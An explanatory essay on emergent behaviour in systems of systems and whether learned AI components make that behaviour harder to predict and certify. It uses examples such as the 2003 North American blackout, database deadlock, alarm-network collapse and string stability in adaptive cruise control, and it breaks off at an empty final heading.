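# Emergent behaviour in systems of systems, and why AI components make it harder to predict

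## Systems of systems, learned components and the claim to be examined

A system of systems is a set of independently owned and operated systems that together do something none of them can do alone. In air transport, for example, airlines, airports and air traffic controllers each run their own equipment for their own reasons, and passengers can cross a continent because the equipment works together. The Internet and money transfer between banks are other examples. Engineers first took up the idea mainly in defence, which still leads the field. SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an article in an online reference work for systems engineers, reports that 31 IEEE papers on the subject from 2021 to 2023 dealt with defence, 22 with transportation and 10 with health.

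Systems of systems can behave in ways that surprise people who understand every part of them. Many of the parts now contain software trained on data rather than written as rules. The question is whether this makes surprising behaviour harder to predict, and harder to rule out to the satisfaction of a safety authority.

### What counts as a system of systems

The joint ISO/IEC/IEEE standard 21839, *Systems and software engineering* (2019), gives the usual definition of a system of systems. It is a group of systems or elements that interact to provide a "unique capability" that no member could achieve alone. Each member, called a constituent system, is useful on its own, has its own development, management, goals and resources, and may belong to several systems of systems at once. "Element" is a broader term for any part at any level, including a shared facility or an agreed procedure that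 would hardly count as a system. DIN's *Systems and software engineering*, a catalogue entry from the German standards institute, lists an April 2026 draft of a new edition.

The standard's further requirement that a constituent system be independent is important because without it the definition would include a personal computer, whose disk drive, monitor and processor are also systems. Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, used that example to show that the phrase "system of systems" does not distinguish anything by itself.

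Engineers usually describe a system of systems by Maier's five characteristics: operational independence, managerial independence, geographic distribution, emergent behaviour and evolutionary development. *Looking back and forward* (Cavalcante, Batista and Oquendo, 2024) illustrates them with drones that belong to different city councils and join up to watch a flood zone. Each drone can fly its own council's missions without the others (operational independence), and each council manages its own drones (managerial independence). The drones are physically separate, so at most information passes between them (geographic distribution). Councils buy new drones and retire old ones, so the development of the whole never finishes (evolutionary development). The drones also fly as a flock that splits and re-forms, which no single drone can do. This is emergent behaviour, which is roughly behaviour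 of the whole that comes from interactions and that no element shows in isolation.

Maier made two of the five characteristics requirements for a system of systems. The parts must be able to do useful work for their owners when separated from the whole (operational independence), and they must actually continue to be run, at least partly, for those owners' purposes (managerial independence). Size, complexity and distance do not determine whether a system qualifies.

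An airliner is a complex system rather than a system of systems. It has a vast number of parts from many suppliers, but an engine cannot transport passengers on its own, and one manufacturer decides what fits together and is responsible for the result. Air traffic management, which SEBoK gives as an example of a long-lived system of systems, joins control centres, airports and aircraft. Their owners buy, staff and upgrade them separately, and each would still be of some use if the links between them failed. ISO/IEC/IEEE draw the boundary one level higher and list air traffic management systems, airports and aircraft as constituent systems of air transport as a whole. The two descriptions are compatible, because a system of systems at one level can be a constituent system at the next.

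Maier had two reasons for basing the definition on independence. The first is that independence affects what a designer can control. Distance limits the kinds of connection possible between parts, but an air defence network with one purchasing authority and one command poses much the same design problem on a single warship as it does across hundreds of square miles. Without a single authority, the designer no longer controls the parts and can design mostly just the interfaces, meaning the agreed forms in which the parts exchange data.

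The second reason is that projects which meet only one of the two criteria tend to run into trouble. Maier's example was the International Space Station, then under construction. National space agencies were developing its components fairly independently, but most of the components could do little or nothing on their own. The station could not stay in orbit without one Russian component, and the organisation in charge of integration had limited means of ensuring that this component arrived on time, or at all.

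Not everyone accepts Maier's rule. *On the Systems Engineering and Management of Systems of Systems and Federations of Systems* (Sage and Cuppan, 2001) credits Maier with all five characteristics but applies the term wherever a majority of them are present. Cavalcante and colleagues require all five. The choice of rule matters in borderline cases. A continental telephone network run by one company could meet the majority rule without any independence among its parts, because it is spread out, it evolves, and the whole does what no single exchange can do. Independently run weapons and sensors that share one ship's power supply might fail the five-characteristic rule only because they are not geographically spread out. Maier's rule is more useful for questions about prediction because it picks out the cases in which somebody else can change a part.

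### Who can order a change

Systems of systems differ in how much authority anyone has over the whole. A companion standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 21841, *Systems and software engineering* (2019), sorts them into four types. In practice, the types differ in who can order a change to a constituent system.

| Type | Who can order a change to a constituent system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | A central manager, who runs the whole for set purposes. The constituent systems could work alone but normally take second place to the whole. | An integrated air defence network |
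| Acknowledged | Only its owner. The whole has a manager, objectives and resources of its own, but the manager has to reach an agreement with the owner. | A battle-management system that several armed services share |
| Collaborative | Only its owner. The owners agree on central purposes and take part more or less voluntarily. | The Internet |
| Virtual | Only its owner, and there is no central manager or agreed purpose to appeal to. | The World Wide Web, or a national economy |

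Maier's 1998 paper includes only the other three types, not the acknowledged one. But Maier did give the battle-management example, as a case where a procedure that secures cooperation within one service may not be enough across several.

A system of systems can have rules without a central authority to give orders. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a volunteer body, develops technical standards for the Internet but cannot force anyone to follow them. Any enforcement comes from the large service providers, which can refuse to carry traffic that breaks the standards. A system can also change type over time. The Internet began as a directed system under the US Advanced Research Projects Agency and gradually became collaborative. SEBoK notes that most real cases mix the types.

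The designer of a directed system can, up to a point, require a constituent system to act against its owner's interest. A designer who mistakes a collaborative system for a directed one will count on cooperation that does not reliably come. With a virtual system, the risk is that purposes no one planned for will appear. Maier pointed to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, and to the Web. Both began as ways to exchange research information and had acquired undesired and even illegal uses by 1998. According to SEBoK, engineers increasingly recognise that most systems of systems are collaborative or virtual, which would mean that in most of them nobody can order a change to the whole.

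### Learned components and pipelines

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data. One example is software that finds pedestrians in camera images. To write it as rules, a programmer would have to define, in terms of pixel brightness and colour, what a pedestrian looks like in rain, at dusk or half hidden behind a van. Developers get much further by training the software on many thousands of images in which people have marked the pedestrians.

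The component starts as a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, often many millions, called parameters. During training, a program feeds in an image, compares the output with the marked answer, calculates the size of the error, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. After many repetitions, the outputs mostly match the marked answers. The finished component is the function with its final parameter values, and it contains no written definition of a pedestrian.

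Developers then score the component on a test set, a collection of marked examples that they kept out of training. The simplest score is accuracy. If the test set has $n$ inputs $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, and the component $f$ gives the answer $f(x_i)$, then

$$\text{accuracy}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

where the term after the summation sign is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A component that gets 9,800 out of 10,000 images right has an accuracy of 98%. A second component with the same score may fail on a different 200 images. For finding objects in images developers use somewhat more elaborate measures, which penalise both missed objects and false alarms, but these too are averages over a test set. They are a guide to performance in use only so far as the test images resemble what the component will meet there.

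Learned components rarely work alone. A pipeline is a chain or network of components in which the output of one is the input of another. In a simple driving system, for example, a camera might take ten images a second. A detector receives each image and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. A tracker receives the boxes, matches those that belong to the same object in successive images, and uses the matches to estimate each object's direction and speed. A planner receives the list of tracked objects and chooses a path and speed for the car.

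In this design the planner receives only the tracker's list, and the tracker receives only the detector's boxes, so small choices at one stage affect later stages. To reduce false alarms, the tracker's developers might have it report an object only after a box has appeared in three images in a row. The tracker would then report a pedestrian to the planner two tenths of a second after the detector first found them. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels nearly three metres in that time. Whether the delay matters depends on how the planner brakes.

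Each stage can have its own team and its own score. The detector is scored on the objects it finds, the tracker on keeping track of which object is which, and the planner on safe and comfortable driving. Any of the three may be learned or hand-written. Some developers instead train one large network to do most of the job, which removes the boundaries between stages, but the car still has to interact with other road users.

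A car is a constituent of a system of systems when it joins a wider transport network. The pipeline inside one manufacturer's car is not itself a system of systems, because its parts have neither kind of independence. Maier's third main example, after air defence and the Internet, was intelligent transport, in which people buy their own vehicles, public agencies run the traffic controls, and drivers choose whether to share their routes. When Maier wrote, nobody in the United States controlled the standards for all this. If each vehicle also has a learned detector, and several makers each retrain theirs when they see fit, the transport network becomes a system of systems with learned components.

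### The argument

The claim that AI components make systems of systems harder to predict can be set out in four premises and a conclusion.

1. The performance of the whole depends on interactions between elements as well as on the elements themselves.
2. Engineers foresee interactions by reasoning from specifications, which state what a component must do for each permitted input, and from limits on which elements may interact at all.
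3. Learned components weaken that reasoning.
4. Independent owners, each changing their own part, weaken it further.

Undesired interactions therefore become harder to foresee, and the system becomes harder to certify. An undesired interaction is one that harms the performance or safety of the whole, even if every element works as its owner intended. Certifying a system means obtaining a formal finding from an authority or assessor that it meets stated safety requirements.

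Systems of systems were hard to predict before they included machine learning. SEBoK lists unexpected behaviour among their standing problems, even where engineers understand each constituent system well. The argument is that learned components make them even harder to predict.

Premises 3 and 4 can also be tested separately. A driving pipeline with a single owner tests premise 3 without premise 4, and the Internet of the 1990s did the reverse. Separate evidence for each would not justify the word "further" in premise 4, because the two difficulties might overlap, or one might partly offset the other. For example, an owner who can retrain a component quickly may adapt to a neighbour's change sooner than one who has to rewrite it by hand.

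The argument depends heavily on premise 2, which is easy to overlook. If engineers find most interactions by running the system and watching, then weaker specifications hinder them less than the argument supposes. SEBoK gives this some support, reporting that often the only good measure of how a system of systems performs comes from actual operations, or from estimates based on modelling, simulation and analysis. Certification would still be a problem, because an assessor usually wants evidence before the system goes into service.

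## What "emergent" means to engineers

The argument's first premise is that the performance of the whole depends on interactions between the elements as well as on the elements themselves. Engineers call behaviour that comes from such interactions emergent, but they disagree about what else the word implies. Some use it for anything the whole does that none of its parts can do, while others reserve it for behaviour that surprises people. The second usage makes emergent behaviour hard to predict by definition, which would settle part of the question about AI components without any evidence.

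### The main definitions

One common definition comes from the British systems theorist Peter Checkland, who described emergent properties as "meaningful only when attributed to the whole, not to its parts". *Emergence*, another SEBoK article, by Adcock, Jackson and colleagues, quotes this definition and gives ammonia as one example, a pungent gas that forms from two odourless ones.

In *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues wanted a definition that does not depend on who is watching the system. They call a phenomenon of the whole emergent if and only if it is "of a new kind" compared with what the parts show on their own, meaning that the concepts needed to explain it are absent from the world of the isolated parts. They call any other phenomenon of the whole "resultant".

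Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, do require surprise. They were writing for researchers who build lifelike behaviour into software and robots, and they thought these researchers used the word "emergent" too freely. Under their test, the designer must have described the local interactions between components in one language, and an observer who knows the design must describe the running system's behaviour in another. The observer must also find the link between the two far from obvious, and so be surprised.

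These definitions give different answers for the weight of a fleet of lorries, the lap time of a racing car, and a "glider" in Conway's Game of Life. The Game of Life runs on a grid of cells, each either alive or dead. At every step, a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five living cells that re-forms after four steps, one cell further along the diagonal, so it seems to travel across the grid.

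| Case | Checkland: meaningful only for the whole | Kopetz and colleagues: of a new kind | Ronald and colleagues: surprising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a fleet | Not emergent. Each lorry has a weight. | Resultant. The total needs no concept beyond weight. | Not emergent. A sum surprises nobody. |
| Lap time | Emergent. A tyre or an engine has no lap time. | Probably emergent. Laps and corners mean nothing to an engine on a test bench. | Emergent only if the observer cannot see how the design leads to the time. |
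| Glider | Emergent. The cells stay where they are and only the pattern moves. | Emergent. Movement is new in a world of fixed cells. | Emergent to a newcomer, but not to someone who knows the game well. |

Kopetz and colleagues discuss the glider themselves. The other answers come from applying each definition to the case, and the lap time is the least certain. The weight of a fleet is a plain sum, and it stays the same however the lorries line up. A lap time is

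$$T=\oint \frac{ds}{v(s)}$$

where $s$ is the position on the track and $v(s)$ is the car's speed there. The speed at each point depends jointly on grip, power, weight, the driver and the weather, so nobody can split $T$ into a share for each part. But force, mass and friction are enough to explain the speed, and all of those concepts apply to isolated parts. A strict reader of Kopetz and colleagues could therefore call the lap time resultant. Their definition removes the observer's surprise but still leaves someone to judge which concepts count as new.

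Ronald and colleagues accept that a behaviour can stop counting as emergent once it no longer surprises people. They write that simulated birds that formed flocks by following three steering rules were a clear case of emergence in 1987, but might no longer qualify because the technique has become so common in computer graphics. They also disagree with a robot designer who called his robot's wall-following emergent. It resulted from two simpler behaviours, avoiding obstacles and seeking walls, and they think anyone who knows those two could predict it.

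In *Emergence as a Subject of Research, Research Methods, and Engineering Knowledge*, Ferris argues that this shifting boundary is a reason to drop surprise from the definition. If surprise were required, an unexpected property would count as emergent in the first system a builder assembles but not in a second, identical one. Ferris also objects that an engineer's job is to produce effects that the separate parts lack, and that a definition limited to surprises would leave out the effects engineers intended. Ferris's own definition covers any characteristic that arises from assembling the elements and that none of them shows alone.

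This definition is better for testing a claim about prediction, because it leaves open whether anyone can predict the behaviour. An airliner's flight is emergent under this definition, even though its designers expect it.

### Emergent performance

Emergent performance is how well a whole system does its job, when that depends on interactions between the elements as well as on the elements themselves. A racing car's lap time is a measure of it. The team knows the car will have a lap time and wants to know what it will be. Adcock and colleagues contrast lap time with a vehicle's centre of gravity and top speed, which follow fairly simply from the parts. They write that the best lap time takes both good design and feedback from real laps under race conditions.

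Ordinary cars go through similar measurements. Ferris gives crash, fuel consumption and emissions tests as examples of experiments on the emergent characteristics of a whole vehicle. Because these tests are expensive, the standards set only a few scenarios, meant to represent the conditions a car may meet. Engineers explore slightly different conditions only in simulation, if at all. A manufacturer can therefore design for the exact tests and neglect what happens at, say, a slightly different angle of impact. Measuring a whole system takes account of interactions between its parts, but only under the test conditions. A learned component's accuracy score is also limited to the conditions under which it was measured.

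Emergent behaviour can also be wanted by one party and unwanted by another, as Ferris points out, even though the assembly of components is identical. Axelsson (2022), in *What Systems Engineers Should Know About Emergence*, treats traffic flow as emergent because it depends on the speeds and routes that individual drivers choose, and notes that services which collect reports of jams and guide drivers around them can improve it. Suppose such a service sends drivers down a quiet residential street. The new traffic pattern shortens average journey times but brings noise and danger to residents, so whether performance has improved depends on what is measured.

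A manager can choose the measure within a single company, but nobody can impose one on all the owners in a collaborative or virtual system of systems. One owner may therefore have good reason to continue an interaction that another wants to stop.

### Two meanings of "strong emergence"

Many writers divide emergence into weaker and stronger kinds, but their scales differ. Adcock and colleagues take theirs from a lecture course by Scott Page, who studies complex systems. In their account, "simple" emergence occurs in orderly systems, and engineers can predict it. An example is an aircraft's controlled flight, which requires wings, engines and controls joined in the right way. "Weak" emergence is expected and wanted, or at least allowed for, but nobody can work out its level from knowledge of the components alone. "Strong" emergence is unexpected, and appears only when engineers simulate or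 test the system or, worse, when the system meets a situation in operation that they had not anticipated.

Philosophers usually mean something else by "emergent". In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau starts from "nominal" emergence, which covers any property that a whole can have and its parts cannot. The shape of a circle is nominally emergent because the points that make it up have no shape. Bedau also calls it resultant, because it follows directly from all the points being the same distance from the centre. Kopetz and colleagues would not call a property resultant just because someone can derive it, so the meaning of "resultant" also varies between authors.

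Bedau's weak emergence is narrower. A property is weakly emergent if it follows from the complete facts about the parts, but can be derived only by simulating their interactions step by step. Bedau illustrates this with another five-cell pattern in the Game of Life, the R-pentomino, which grows wildly and throws off gliders. To find out whether it grows for ever, one has to run the game. The growth stops after 1,103 steps, and what remains near the starting position fits into an area of 51 by 109 cells. A lone glider is much easier to predict. Working through four steps by hand is enough to show that it will have moved $n$ cells along the diagonal after $4n$ steps.

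Bedau uses "strong emergence" to mean that the whole has causal powers that nobody could explain from the parts, even in principle. The usual candidate is consciousness. According to Axelsson, the philosopher David Chalmers holds that strong emergence exists but that consciousness is the only example. Bedau sees no evidence that strong emergence plays any role in contemporary science.

The end of the R-pentomino's growth is therefore weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, and would have been strongly emergent in SEBoK's sense for the first person who watched it without expecting it. Bar-Yam (2004) uses the term differently, calling a property strongly emergent if it lies neither in the parts nor in the interactions between them. The example is a string of bits, each on or off, of which an odd number must be on. This rule is a property of the whole set of permitted strings and cannot be inferred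 from any single string.

The difference matters when SEBoK describes systems of systems as particularly subject to strong emergence. Adcock and colleagues argue that because the constituent systems were designed to work independently, their interactions are likely to produce something unexpected. That is a good reason to expect surprises, but it does not support their further claim that "chaotic or truly unpredictable" emergence is also likely. Designers may fail to foresee an interaction because they never looked at the two systems together. Elsewhere, the same article separates properties that people could have predicted but did not consider from properties that nobody could derive from the parts. It gives the weather as an example of something that is predictable in theory but can be predicted only to a certain accuracy in practice.

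Machine-learning researchers use "emergent abilities" to mean things that a large model can do and smaller models of the same kind cannot, such as arithmetic with long numbers. They compare a model with smaller models, whereas engineers compare a whole with its own parts. Two small models joined in a pipeline can produce emergent behaviour in the engineers' sense even if neither has any emergent abilities. A model can also gain an emergent ability when its developers scale it up, even if it never interacts with another system.

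### Emergence as a matter of degree

Axelsson would replace the separate kinds with a continuous scale. The usual kinds differ in how hard it is to deduce the behaviour of the whole from the elements, and difficulty comes in degrees. The weight of a lorry's load would be at the bottom of such a scale, because the arrangement of the load makes no difference. The load's centre of gravity does depend on the arrangement, but one line of arithmetic gives its position along the lorry:

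$$\bar{x}=\frac{\sum_i m_i x_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

where $m_i$ is the mass of item $i$ and $x_i$ is its position. A lap time would come higher, since it takes a model of the car, the driver and the track. The fate of the R-pentomino would be higher still.

Bedau also accepts that weak emergence comes in degrees, but thinks the degree depends on which derivations exist, not on which ones an observer has found. Even an imaginary calculator many orders of magnitude faster than any human would have to go through every step of a weakly emergent process. If someone found a short cut, that would show that the property had never been weakly emergent.

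For Axelsson, the degree of emergence depends on the observer, including what the observer already knows, how much computing power is available and how the observer divides the system into elements. This follows *Detection and emergence* (Bonabeau and Dessalles, 1997), which treats emergence as a form of detection and so includes an observer in its definition. Axelsson argues that engineers lose little by accepting this, because the people who want something from a system are always there to observe it, and only the effects they observe matter to the project.

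Engineers work to deadlines, but a weakly emergent behaviour may need a simulation whose length nobody can know in advance. Even a behaviour that is easy to calculate may depend on the exact state of a very large number of elements at the same moment, which may be infeasible to collect. Axelsson concludes that in both situations engineers have to treat the behaviour as if it were strongly emergent in the philosophers' sense. They should model how it relates to other quantities at the level of the whole instead of trying to derive it from the elements. A traffic engineer, for example, can relate the flow on a road to the density of cars without modelling each driver.

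There is some experimental support for this approach. Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, tried to predict large-scale properties of the Game of Life in several ways. Simple models that dealt only in large-scale quantities predicted them easily, while a model built up from the behaviour of the cells failed significantly. But the successful models worked only after Schmickl had fitted them to data from simulations. An engineer who wants to predict a new system of systems has no such data yet. (Despite the title, the result is not strong emergence in Bedau's sense, because anyone can obtain the right answer by running the game.)

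Axelsson's advice to treat the two kinds of unpredictability alike makes sense when a decision cannot wait, but it would be a mistake to keep following it after the deadline. More computing power or data can make a behaviour predictable if it is unpredictable only in practice, but not if it is unpredictable in principle. In a system of systems, the missing data often belongs to another owner who might share it if asked, and an engineer who has classified the behaviour as "strongly emergent" has less reason to ask.

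### Expected or unexpected, beneficial or detrimental

Kopetz and colleagues keep surprise out of their definition and bring it back as a separate label. They sort the emergent behaviour of a system of systems by whether its designers expected it and whether it helps or harms the system's mission, which gives four quadrants:

| | Beneficial | Detrimental |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | The normal case, and the result of deliberate design | Avoidable, if designers follow the proper rules |
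| Unexpected | A pleasant surprise | The problematic case, and a possible cause of catastrophic accidents |

A behaviour can move between quadrants without changing. Kopetz and colleagues give the example of deadlock. When computers began to run several programs at once, operators occasionally found that the whole system had stopped for good, although each program ran flawlessly alone. At first nobody could explain it. The full explanation, which arrived around 1970, is that each of two programs can hold something the other needs, so both wait for ever. Computing students now learn several ways to deal with it. Deadlock has moved from unexpected and detrimental to expected and detrimental, and they want designers to move as many other behaviours as possible in the same direction.

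Engineers may still be unable to predict when a deadlock will occur. Kopetz and colleagues explain that if two programs make the same request at exactly the same instant, nobody can predict, even in theory, which will win, because the outcome depends on an unstable state in the hardware. But engineers know that deadlock can occur and how to design against it, which is usually more valuable for safety than knowing when it will happen.

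When a system of systems has several owners, one behaviour can belong in several quadrants. A navigation company may fully expect its service to fill a side street with cars, while the town council does not. The company may also count the result as a success. Calling a behaviour "expected" or "beneficial" therefore requires saying who expected it or who benefits.

### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003 a power failure hit an area of the United States and Canada with an estimated 50 million people. Adcock and colleagues use it as an example of strong emergence, in the sense of unexpected behaviour. They describe a cascading shutdown that resulted from the design of the system and state that "there was no equipment failure". They cite the official inquiry report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

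The inquiry instead traced the start of the blackout, in Ohio, to deficiencies in "specific practices, equipment, and human decisions". The equipment included the alarm software of FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. Operators cannot watch thousands of readings at once, so they rely on alarms to alert them to changes. Shortly after 14:14 the software stalled while processing an alarm, and new data piled up until its memory buffers overflowed. The server that ran it failed at 14:41. A backup server automatically took over all the programs, including the stalled one, and failed 13 minutes later. FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the first server at 15:08 but did not check with the control room whether the alarms were working again, and they were not. According to the Task Force, nobody in the control room realised for more than an hour that the computer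 systems were faulty.

During that time FirstEnergy lost three major transmission lines, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. None was carrying more than its emergency rating, and the first was at only 44% of it. Each disconnected after touching a tree that had grown too tall. When a line disconnects, its power shifts to the remaining lines, so every loss put more load on the rest. A neighbouring utility had phoned at 14:32 to report that one of these lines had briefly disconnected, but the FirstEnergy operator had no alarm to match the report and dismissed it. The regional coordinator, Midwest ISO, might have given a warning, but its own analysis software was effectively out of service for most of the afternoon, at first because an analyst had switched off its automatic trigger to fix a problem and forgotten to switch it back on.

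SEBoK's description fits the next stage better. At 16:05:57 another line disconnected and set off the wider collapse, and by 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. Protective relays, which disconnect a line when they detect a fault such as a short circuit, disconnected many of the key lines. They measured high current and low voltage, which can indicate a fault but in this case came from overload. Each relay responded as its settings required to protect its own line, and together the disconnections spread the blackout far beyond Ohio. Nobody had coordinated the settings across the region to limit a cascade, and the Task Force notes that they were never intended to do that.

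The blackout was emergent even though it involved equipment failure, since the definition of emergent behaviour does not require every part to be working. The inquiry's simulations showed that just before the first line touched a tree, the grid could have survived any one of more than 800 failures, including the loss of that line. It took a combination of dead alarms, overgrown trees, dismissed phone calls and badly coordinated relays to bring the grid down, and several organisations were responsible for different parts. SEBoK's version leaves out the software, but blaming only the software would be just as misleading, since the alarms did not carry any power.

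The blackout was detrimental, but whether it was unexpected depends on the observer. Calls from outside about lost lines surprised the operators in FirstEnergy's control room. One employee with operator experience, however, told investigators that the alarm failure was no surprise because alarms often failed. FirstEnergy maintained that this kind of failure was new. The Task Force criticised the company for not having studied what would happen if several things went wrong together. With such studies, the company might have expected at least part of the sequence of events.

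The blackout wasn't strongly emergent in the philosophers' sense either, because the investigators could explain it from the parts and their interactions. By the time they published, they had modelled the cascade mathematically up to 16:10:40, nearly five minutes after it began. But they warned that the work was so complex that it might never be possible to completely prove any theory about the fastest events.

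## How elements and allowable interactions produce the behaviour of the whole

In the 2003 blackout, relays that each protected their own line together spread the failure across a region. No one could have predicted this from a description of one relay. According to Adcock and colleagues, a system's behaviour comes from the behaviour and properties of its elements combined with its structure, or "allowable interactions", and a stimulus from the environment may trigger or influence it. In the blackout, the grid's connections determined which relays could affect which others, and overgrown trees were the stimulus.

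### Intended, permitted and merely possible interactions

A chip bank card shows why it matters which interactions a design allows. The card's designers intend a shop's terminal to request payment approval from the card. The design also permits a terminal to send other commands, in an order that nobody intended. The chip also gives off faint electromagnetic radiation as it calculates. No interface provides for this, but it is physically possible to pick up the radiation, and Kopetz and colleagues mention attacks on smart cards that work this way.

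Allowable interactions are those the structure permits, including the payment request and the odd sequence of commands but not the radiation. An engineer can remove a permitted interaction by changing the structure, for example by making the card refuse commands that arrive in the wrong order. Blocking the radiation requires a physical barrier such as shielding, which someone must first think to add.

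Designers usually intend only a small share of the interactions they permit. If any element may interact with any other, $n$ elements form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, or 45 for ten elements and 4,950 for a hundred. Larger groups and the order of events add further possibilities. In a system of systems, the owners can also create new combinations without asking anyone. For example, adaptive cruise control uses a sensor to keep a set gap to the car ahead. Its designers intend one car to follow another, but ten such cars of different makes can line up on a road without anyone's approval.

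### Messages, physical channels and hidden channels

A message carries data unchanged from a sender to one or more receivers, but a receiver can still misinterpret the data because its meaning depends on context. If an American system sends the temperature "40" in degrees Fahrenheit and a European system reads it as Celsius, the reading is about 36 degrees Celsius too high, even though the number arrived intact. Kopetz and colleagues write that such mismatches have caused severe accidents.

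Elements can also affect one another through the physical world they share. When a driver brakes, the driver behind sees the gap shrink. Kopetz and colleagues call this a "stigmergic" flow of information. Unlike a message, this information can change on the way because other processes also act on the environment. For example, the slope of the road also affects the gap between the cars. The relays in the blackout affected one another in the same way, through the current and voltage on the lines, without exchanging messages. A diagram of only the data links between them would have omitted this key interaction.

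A hidden channel is a route that the sender does not know about and the designers did not record. For instance, two programs on one computer may exchange no data, but if one works the processor hard enough to overheat it, the processor slows down and the other program runs late. A physical channel is not hidden if the designers have recorded it, as cruise control designers have recorded the gap between cars.

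Hidden channels are troublesome mainly because they can complete a loop that nobody is looking for. Kopetz and colleagues recommend identifying them or insulating against them, for example with firewalls. They also admit that most systems of systems contain old or bought-in parts that engineers know very little about. An engineer can trace information up to the interface of such a part, but often can't follow it inside.

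### Causal loops, cascades and delays

A causal loop forms when the parts produce the behaviour of the whole and the whole then restricts the parts. For example, drivers who slow down make the traffic denser, and dense traffic forces drivers to slow down. Kopetz and colleagues conjecture that emergent behaviour is likely wherever such a loop exists, though they allow that there may be mechanisms nobody has identified yet.

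Engineers also build such loops on purpose. Every computer in a network has a clock that runs slightly fast or slow. To keep a common time, the computers regularly exchange readings, each calculates an agreed value, and each resets its own clock to match. The agreed time stays reliable despite $k$ faulty clocks if the total number of clocks $N$ satisfies

$$N \geq 3k+1$$

so four clocks can tolerate one faulty clock and seven can tolerate two. A single clock cannot tolerate its own failure. The loop doesn't alter the crystals inside the clocks, which go on running at their own speeds. It only corrects the count.

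In a cascade, a change in one part causes changes in others, which cause further changes, as in an avalanche or an epidemic. A cascade tends to die out if each change sets off fewer than one further change on average, and it can spread widely if each sets off more than one. Systems on either side of that threshold may look much the same until a cascade starts.

Delay can turn a sensible correction into a harmful one. Somebody who turns up the hot tap because the shower is still cold will get scalded if the pipe is long, and may then turn it down too far. Kopetz and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which varying delays played a key role in unwanted emergent behaviour. Two parts can also harm each other by competing for something both need, which is how deadlock occurs.

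### Deadlock in a seat-reservation system

Kopetz and colleagues illustrate deadlock with a seat reservation system. A booking changes two records, one for the money and one for the seat, and each record has a lock so that only one program can change it at a time. The lock is a number that starts at 1. Before changing a record, a program checks the number and, if it is 1, sets it to 0. Any other program that needs the record then waits until the first has finished and set the number back to 1.

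Programs of type A lock the money first and then the seat, while programs of type B do it the other way round. Any number of type A programs can run together without trouble, because whichever locks the money can always go on to lock the seat. The same is true of type B. But if A and B run together, this can happen:

| Step | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Locks the money record | |
| 2 | | Locks the seat record |
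| 3 | Waits for the seat record | |
| 4 | | Waits for the money record |

Two programs are stuck because each holds a lock that the other needs and will not release it until it has finished. Both programs follow their instructions correctly and the hardware works, but the system permits a sequence of interactions that nobody intended.

The deadlock occurs only if B takes its lock in the short interval between A's two requests, so testers may run the programs together many times without seeing it. A single owner who understands the problem can prevent it by making both programs take the locks in the same order. If an airline owns program A and a travel agency owns program B, one of them has to persuade the other to change, and each can point out that its own program has never failed when run alone.

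### An alarm network that collapses under its own messages

Kopetz and colleagues also describe an industrial plant where sensors send an alarm when a reading passes a set limit. Many alarm networks make the sensor resend any message that the receiver has not acknowledged in time. This rule is reasonable for one sensor, since the message may have been lost. But a single serious fault can set off many alarms at once. The network slows down, acknowledgements arrive late, and sensors resend messages that are still waiting in a queue. The copies slow the network further, and it can collapse.

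Suppose, for illustration, that the network carries 1,000 messages a second in order of arrival, and that each sensor repeats its alarm every second until it receives an acknowledgement. A fault sets off 3,000 alarms at once, followed by 400 new ones every second. The network could easily carry 400 a second if the queue were empty. But the first 3,000 alarms create a three-second queue, so each new alarm is sent about three times before its acknowledgement arrives. The 400 new alarms therefore produce about 1,200 messages a second, which is more than the network can carry. The queue grows, and later alarms are sent four or five times each.

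At 400 alarms a second, the same network can therefore run smoothly or fail, depending on what happened a few seconds earlier. A cascade starts the trouble, and a loop of delay and competition for capacity keeps it going. Designers can weaken the loop by making each sensor wait longer before retrying after each failed attempt. Testing one sensor, or the whole network on a quiet day, is unlikely to show them that this is needed.

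### String stability

A line of cars is a simpler case, because each car responds mainly to the one in front. Suppose the leader briefly slows by $d_0$ and each following car slows by $g$ times as much as the car ahead. The factor $g$ is called the gain. The $n$th follower then slows by

$$d_n = g^n d_0$$

If the leader slows by 2 metres per second and the gain is 1.1, the tenth follower slows by about 5.2 metres per second. With a gain of 0.95, it slows by only about 1.2. If the line is travelling at 100 kilometres an hour and the gain stays at 1.1 throughout, the 28th follower stops in a traffic jam with no visible cause.

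No pair of cars looks dangerous on its own, so the instability is visible only across the whole line. The first follower, for example, slows by 2.2 metres per second instead of 2, keeps a safe gap by its own measure, and returns to its former speed.

A cruise control is locally stable if the car settles back to its set gap behind a leader at constant speed. A line of cars is string stable if disturbances do not grow as they pass from car to car. In real cars, how much a disturbance grows or shrinks also depends on how quickly the leader's speed changes, so a string-unstable line may still damp some disturbances. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) found that their models of a 2015 electric car's cruise control were string unstable, but that moderately long lines of the simulated cars still damped some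 disturbances.

String stability is harder to achieve than local stability, as Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, show with a simple model. In the model, each car has a time gap $T$, which is how many seconds it stays behind the car ahead, and a relaxation time $\tau$, which is roughly how long it takes to adjust its speed. Any positive values make the car locally stable, but string stability also requires

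$$T \geq 2\tau$$

A car that keeps a gap of 1.5 seconds and takes one second to adjust is therefore locally stable but string unstable. Its maker can fix this by lengthening the gap, which leaves room for fewer cars on the road, or by making the car adjust faster, which may make the ride less comfortable. Korbmacher and colleagues think manufacturers have put comfort first.

### Road tests of adaptive cruise control

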